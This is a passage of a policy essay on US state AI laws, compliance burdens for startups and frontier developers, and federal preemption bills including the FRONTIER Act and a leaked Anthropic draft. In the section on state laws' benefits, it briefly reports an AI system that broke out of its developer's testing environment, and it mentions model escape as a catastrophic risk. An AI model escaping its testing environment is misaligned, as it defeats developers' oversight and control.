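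As deployers, the employers must tell applicants that they use the tool, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, an employer must explain in plain language what part the tool played and how to request more information. A rejected applicant can have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. An employer that rejects 500 Colorado applicants with the tool's help must provide 500 explanations. The startup will probably have to build software that produces them, since its customers will expect it.

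If the tool contributes to unlawful discrimination while an employer is using it as intended, the startup may be liable in proportion to its fault. A contract clause making the employer cover the startup's share would be void.

California's rules on automated decisions, which are separate from SB 53, also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. They apply to businesses that have at least about $28 million in revenue, process the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. The startup is below the revenue threshold, but a hiring tool used by large employers could easily process the information of more than 100,000 people, and many of the startup's customers would be covered even if it were not.

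The two states also define the technology differently. California's rules apply only if the business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. They don't cover a tool that scores applicants if a recruiter understands the score, considers the other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. Colorado's rules would still cover that tool if the score affected the outcome. Where both sets of rules apply, California requires a fuller notice before the decision and Colorado requires a fuller explanation after a rejection, so complying with one state's rules does not satisfy the other's. New York City has required annual bias audits of many automated hiring tools since 2023.

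A startup selling to employers in Denver, Los Angeles and New York therefore faces something like the patchwork Leamer describes, but that patchwork comes from rules on hiring and automated decisions. A federal law that displaced only SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not reduce the startup's obligations.

A frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue, by contrast, owes every duty in SB 53 and, from January, in the RAISE Act. Much of this work is familiar, since both legislatures found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and both laws accept a model's existing system card (the technical report developers often release with a model) if it contains the required information.

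Colorado's law may barely apply to the same company's models. A general chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its terms of use forbid using it for them. Those terms would also stop the startup from building its product on the model, so a developer that wants such customers has to give up the exemption. Even then, it is responsible as a component maker only if it designed, marketed or contracted for the model to be part of a tool for such decisions. A large developer can limit its exposure by choosing what it sells and how, but the startup can't because hiring is its whole business. This difference supports Leamer's point about small companies better than anything in SB 53 does.

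The maximum penalties are also heavier for the startup as a share of revenue. One $20,000 penalty is 0.1 percent of the startup's revenue, while a $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of the frontier developer's.

### Evidence that companies are leaving

Leamer's claim about Colorado is about companies leaving, which is harder to show than compliance costs. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry feared the 2024 Act would cause companies to avoid doing business in the state. Their fears deserve to be taken seriously because they know their own costs, but the fears are predictions from people with an interest in weakening the law, and they concern duties Colorado has since dropped.

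A good test would compare how many AI companies left Colorado with how many left similar states, and separate the law's effect from that of taxes, rents and access to investors. A list of departures would prove little, because companies often move. It would also miss some of the harm that worries Leamer, such as a Texas startup deciding not to sell in Colorado.

The evidence on costs is not much better. In October the US Chamber of Commerce complained in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw 2026) that Colorado's Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis of what its draft rules would cost businesses, and asked for one. The complaint is fair, because the state can't show that the cost is reasonable without such an estimate. But the lack of an estimate doesn't mean that the cost is high enough to make companies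 leave.

The Chamber's objection to the timetable is stronger. The final rules will probably appear shortly before the law takes effect, so companies will have little time to learn exactly what their notices must contain. The attorney general's office has said it will focus first on "egregious and intentional violations," but Crenshaw points out that this promise isn't binding. The Chamber wants companies to have at least twelve months after the final rules are issued. Technology and banking groups also asked for changes to the draft, citing the short timeline and possible conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. A short deadline is presumably hardest on small companies, which are less likely to have compliance staff.

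The state does not seem to be preparing for aggressive enforcement. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the new law's first budget year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. That budget and the 60-day cure period suggest that a small company making an honest effort to comply has little to fear from the attorney general in the near term, though it will still have to pay for legal advice and paperwork.

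The best support for Leamer's view of the 2024 Act comes from Polis and from the Act's sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who called it "pretty aggressive" and said he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time", as CBS News (2026) reported. Their remarks show that the law's own backers thought it needed changing, but not that companies left. Colorado changed the law without any act of Congress, although the lawsuit may have led the legislature to act sooner.

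### Laws that reach smaller companies

The frontier laws apply to only a few large companies, which is the usual reply to complaints about them. California's legislature said in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". But the thresholds may change. The legislature also noted that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation, and the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

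Leamer's allies can also cite the many other state laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. That number overstates the burden on companies, because it includes measures about how state agencies use AI. It also doesn't show how much the laws conflict.

States kept legislating on AI in 2026 despite Trump's order. Levy (2026) reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* that legislators had retreated from broad bills after governors vetoed or otherwise derailed them, and had turned to narrower ones on issues such as children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI. Colorado passed a separate law on chatbots. Since October, Connecticut has required employers to disclose in mass-layoff notices whether AI was involved, according to Mills. New York's legislature passed bills on chatbots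 and automated pricing, and one requiring large employers to report each year on how AI affects hiring and job losses, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

A narrower law is easier to comply with on its own, but a small company that makes a chatbot may have to follow several, which may define chatbots differently or require different disclosures. Leamer's argument about small firms is most convincing for products like chatbots.

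Illinois is the third state with a frontier AI law, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and its law also centers on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, according to a Taiwanese news report, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), whereas SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers only to describe how they use outside assessors. An annual audit would be a substantial new duty, and a developer could not meet it by sending Illinois the documents it had prepared for California and New York. But the duty would fall on the largest developers, not on the small firms Leamer says he wants to protect.

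## AI safety rules: Leamer's objections and the case for state laws

Leamer also objects to safety rules that apply only to the largest developers, which concern for small firms does not explain. He gives a different reason in his Daily Wire op-ed, a response to a policy paper that Anthropic released in May 2026. He accuses the company of using real dangers from China to win regulations that would "cement the company's own market dominance". This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which a company or industry shapes regulation for its own advantage.

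### The op-ed and Anthropic's paper

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures. In one, American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and in the other, Chinese labs have almost caught up. The company thinks the outcome depends mainly on computing power. It wants the government to close loopholes in its export controls on chips, deter Chinese labs from distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and promote American AI abroad.

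Leamer accepts closing the loopholes ("fine") and defending American models against distillation ("absolutely"), though he doubts that such controls are enough and thinks they could push China to build its own chips faster. He objects mainly to what he believes Anthropic wants next.

According to Leamer, Anthropic's "core bet" is that America must first set up a strong domestic safety regime and then negotiate with China on that basis. The paper instead puts a lead in capability first. It argues that a large lead would make safety talks with China more productive and reduce the pressure on companies to rush out models. It does not call for testing mandates, reporting duties or a new regulator.

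Anthropic has asked for such rules elsewhere, as Leamer says. In June it urged Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models and not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In November its chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation also put outside evaluators inside AI companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Amodei, 2026). So Leamer is right about Anthropic's wider aims but reads them into a paper about something else. His claim that the China threat is a pretext for those aims is an inference about motive. The paper is weak evidence for it because Anthropic could have used the threat there to argue for testing mandates but didn't.

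He also says that only Anthropic could navigate the resulting rules. That is hard to believe, because Google and OpenAI have published their own blueprints for federal legislation. OpenAI, whose president is a major donor to Leamer's network, has said that states can create "a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. More plausibly, safety rules could favor the biggest developers over those that have just crossed the threshold, although none of them are small businesses. If complying with a safety law cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be about 0.8 percent of revenue for a challenger with $600 million and 0.05 percent for a company with $10 billion.

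### Cheap models and open models

Leamer argues that cheap, widely used models matter more than the most capable ones, and he quotes Anthropic's remark that "intelligence alone is not sufficient" as an admission that undermines its case. The quotation is accurate, but Anthropic makes the remark as part of its own argument. In the paper, Anthropic ranks capability first among four areas of competition, ahead of adoption at home, distribution abroad and political stability, and then warns that subsidized, low-cost Chinese AI could outweigh a gap in capability. In its bad scenario, China wins poorer markets with products that are cheap and "good enough", the phrase Leamer uses. He also says Anthropic ignores how fast China is closing the gap, but Anthropic describes Chinese labs as "not far behind" and spends several pages explaining why.

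Leamer thinks a model with 80 percent of the capability at 20 percent of the price will win far more customers. He gives no source for those proportions, but the general idea is sensible, and JPMorganChase likewise describes China's strategy as rapid deployment and low-cost open models. Anthropic replies that businesses have so far adopted Chinese open-weight models less than the leading closed ones. It also cares about capability for reasons largely unrelated to market share, such as the advantage a government would gain from being the first to have a model that finds and exploits software flaws on its own. Both sides can be right about the uses they have in mind, since the second-best model may be good enough for a company sorting invoices but not for a government defending its networks against the best one.

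On open-weight models, Leamer concedes that Anthropic's concern "has merit". The paper warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are public, and that Chinese labs often publish models with dangerous uses. But he then says that Anthropic's "implied solution" is to restrict open-source development broadly, and that this would devastate startups, universities and small businesses. The paper's remedies target Chinese labs' access to chips and to American systems, and it proposes no restriction on American open-weight models.

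A broad restriction on open models would hurt people who can't afford to train their own, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains one. A stricter law could still discourage open releases without banning them. If it required developers to recall models or monitor their use, open developers would find it much harder to comply, because they can't do either after publishing the weights. Leamer therefore has reason to watch for such requirements in future bills.

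### Does Leamer object to state rules or to strict ones?

The op-ed criticizes Anthropic's lobbying "at the state and federal level", so Leamer would presumably object to a federal testing mandate too, even though it would apply everywhere and leave no patchwork. The March letter he signed, which Independent Women published, likewise complains about a "fear-based narrative" in state legislatures, which is an objection to how much states want to regulate.

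He has been much less specific about the "basic safety standards" he supports than about what he would leave to the states. He does not seem to have said which developers the standards would cover, whether those developers would have to test their models or report accidents, whether anyone outside the company would check the results, or who would enforce the rules. The March letter calls for a "consistent national standard for AI development" but names no duties for developers.

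The omission makes it hard to tell how far he disagrees with California. SB 53 lets each company choose its own safety methods but requires it to publish and follow them. One could reasonably call that a basic safety standard. If Leamer would accept the same duties in a federal statute, his dispute with California is only about which government should write them. If he wouldn't, he objects to the regulation itself and would accept a single rulebook only if it were less strict than the state laws it replaced.

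### The case for keeping state laws

The best defense of the state frontier laws comes from Salib (2025), a law professor at the University of Houston who is generally skeptical of AI regulation. In his Lawfare article *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, he defended the original RAISE bill while it awaited the governor's signature. He pointed out that it covered only companies spending at least $100 million on training. Few startups have computing budgets that large, and he thought those that do could afford to write a safety plan and follow it. The bill also left the choice of safeguards to the companies, barred private lawsuits and capped the penalties.

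Critics had said that the bill's terms were vague, the attorney general would lack resources, and the burden would be heavier for smaller companies. Salib did not deny that the bill had flaws, but he answered that these objections apply to almost any law. This is also a good reply to part of Leamer's case, because the fixed costs of compliance would weigh more on small firms under a federal law too. A national rulebook removes only the cost of dealing with several governments.

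He also argued that a patchwork was not yet a reason for preemption. A single state safety law has no others to conflict with, and later states would find it easier to copy a well-drafted law than to write their own. If bad laws multiplied, Congress could override them then. Waiting for a federal law would leave the country with no rules against AI catastrophes during years of very fast progress.

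Events since then have mostly supported Salib. New York copied most of California's law, although the Illinois audit requirement shows that states won't always copy each other. Congress still hasn't passed a safety statute. But Salib underestimated how hard it would be to override state laws later. Supporters of preemption have failed repeatedly since mid-2025, so a company facing a bad state law could wait a long time for relief.

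The other main argument for these laws is that they cost little compared with the harms they address. Suppose ten developers each spent $5 million a year on compliance, or $50 million in total. The law would be worth its cost if every 20 years it prevented one event causing $1 billion in damage, the amount SB 53 treats as catastrophic. Preventing events that kill many people would make the case stronger.

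The calculation assumes that paperwork prevents accidents, which nobody has shown. A safety plan helps if having to follow it changes the company's behavior, and an incident report helps if someone who reads it can act. Plausibly, other developers could fix a weakness once they know about it, and legislators could write better rules once they know what has gone wrong. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, made this point in July after an AI system broke out of its developer's testing environment. She called it "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors" in Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Houchin favors preemption, so one can support these duties without wanting states to impose them.

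Some safety advocates think transparency alone is too weak. The first condition that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sets for any federal framework is that developers alone should not set the safety standards. In August, ARI (2026) published a blueprint that would hold each developer's safety framework to minimum federal standards. Like Leamer, ARI wants a national law, but it wants one more demanding than the state laws. ARI also says in the blueprint that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers already face federal control without knowing the rules, and Leamer's own argument for clarity is a reason to write safety criteria into a federal statute rather than leave safety out of it.

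People who hold these views worry that Congress will remove the state duties and put little in their place, as the White House framework would. That objection applies to preemption without equivalent federal duties, not to every federal bill.

### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

The obvious compromise is for developers to accept federal safety duties and for states to give up their own safety rules. In June, Obernolte and Trahan proposed a version in the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. In July, they proposed a narrower version, the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic privately circulated a third version in Congress, and Politico published it on October 16.

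| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety plans and model reports from large frontier developers | Model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, in tiers by developer size | Assessment by outside evaluators, who must report an imminent risk within 72 hours; security protocols |
| State laws displaced | Laws on AI development, for three years | Laws on transparency, auditing and reporting of catastrophic risk | Laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting; state orders suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
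| Status in December 2026 | Discussion draft, partly succeeded by the FRONTIER Act | In House committees since July 23 | Not introduced; Anthropic has promised changes |

The June draft drew heavy criticism for what it would take from the states. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" and gave up existing protections "for nothing in return", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The leaders of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called it a "giveaway to the AI industry". The word "nothing" is unfair, because the draft would have put new duties on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, was more careful. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so sweeping that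 the draft would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it.

Supporters of the draft Great American AI Act saw its limits on preemption as a safeguard. In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), Houchin said the draft preserved states' ability to protect children and would keep Congress engaged as the technology changed. The breadth of the preemption would depend on how courts read phrases like "AI development". A rule about how a company trains a chatbot to treat children could count as a law on AI development, child safety, or both.

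The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this trouble by overriding fewer state laws. It would override the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois but leave child safety laws in place, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Its Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said it covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and that smaller firms could work on new technology instead of "unnecessary federal red tape".

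This bill would be a good test of Leamer's position. It would set a single national standard, spare startups, and require about as much of large developers as the strictest state law does, including independent audits. Neither Leamer nor Build American AI appears to have taken a public position on it. If they opposed it, fragmentation could hardly be the reason. But they could fairly say that it would do little for the small companies they talk about, because it would leave Colorado's law in place.

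The bill's prospects are poor for now. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action since the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Trahan's new preference for a federal floor would also change the bargain, because it would not give Leamer the single rulebook he wants.

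Anthropic's draft is the least demanding about who checks the developers. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they could certify themselves, and the developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that auditors would compete to offer the easiest audits at the lowest price. Hashim pointed out that, under the draft, Commerce could also never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules.

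The draft would make it hard for the government to stop a dangerous model, too. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet SB 53's thresholds for casualties or damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which wouldn't have to defer to the department or the evaluators. If officials are now blocking releases on criteria they won't disclose, that is a decent reason to involve a court. But under the draft, the judge would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft doesn't mention the harm from releasing the model.

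Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including company security and the risks of automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

### Who benefits from the rules

The leaked draft complicates Leamer's charge in the op-ed that Anthropic sought strict rules to protect its position. Five months after the paper he was answering, safety advocates accused the company of seeking weak rules for the same purpose, and Hashim wrote that the draft read like "business interests winning out". Anthropic might well have wanted different things at different times. But if self-interest can explain both strict and weak proposals, we can't use it to judge which proposal is good.

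Critics make the same charge against Leamer's group, since its network's main donors could profit from lighter regulation. This doesn't refute his argument that differing state laws burden small firms, just as Anthropic's revenue doesn't refute its argument for safety tests. A company can benefit from a rule that is also good for the public, and people with no stake in the industry can share the opinions of people who have one. Leamer dislikes Anthropic's paper, for instance, but so does ChinAI, a reader-funded newsletter that attacked it in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*.

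A speaker's financial interest matters more when outsiders can't check the claim. Anyone can read the thresholds in SB 53 to see whether it covers startups. But if a company says a state law would drive it away, or a laboratory says its unreleased models are dangerous enough to need regulation, the public has to rely partly on its word. Both have an interest in the answer, so legislators should ask each for records they can verify, such as what it spent on compliance or what its safety tests found.
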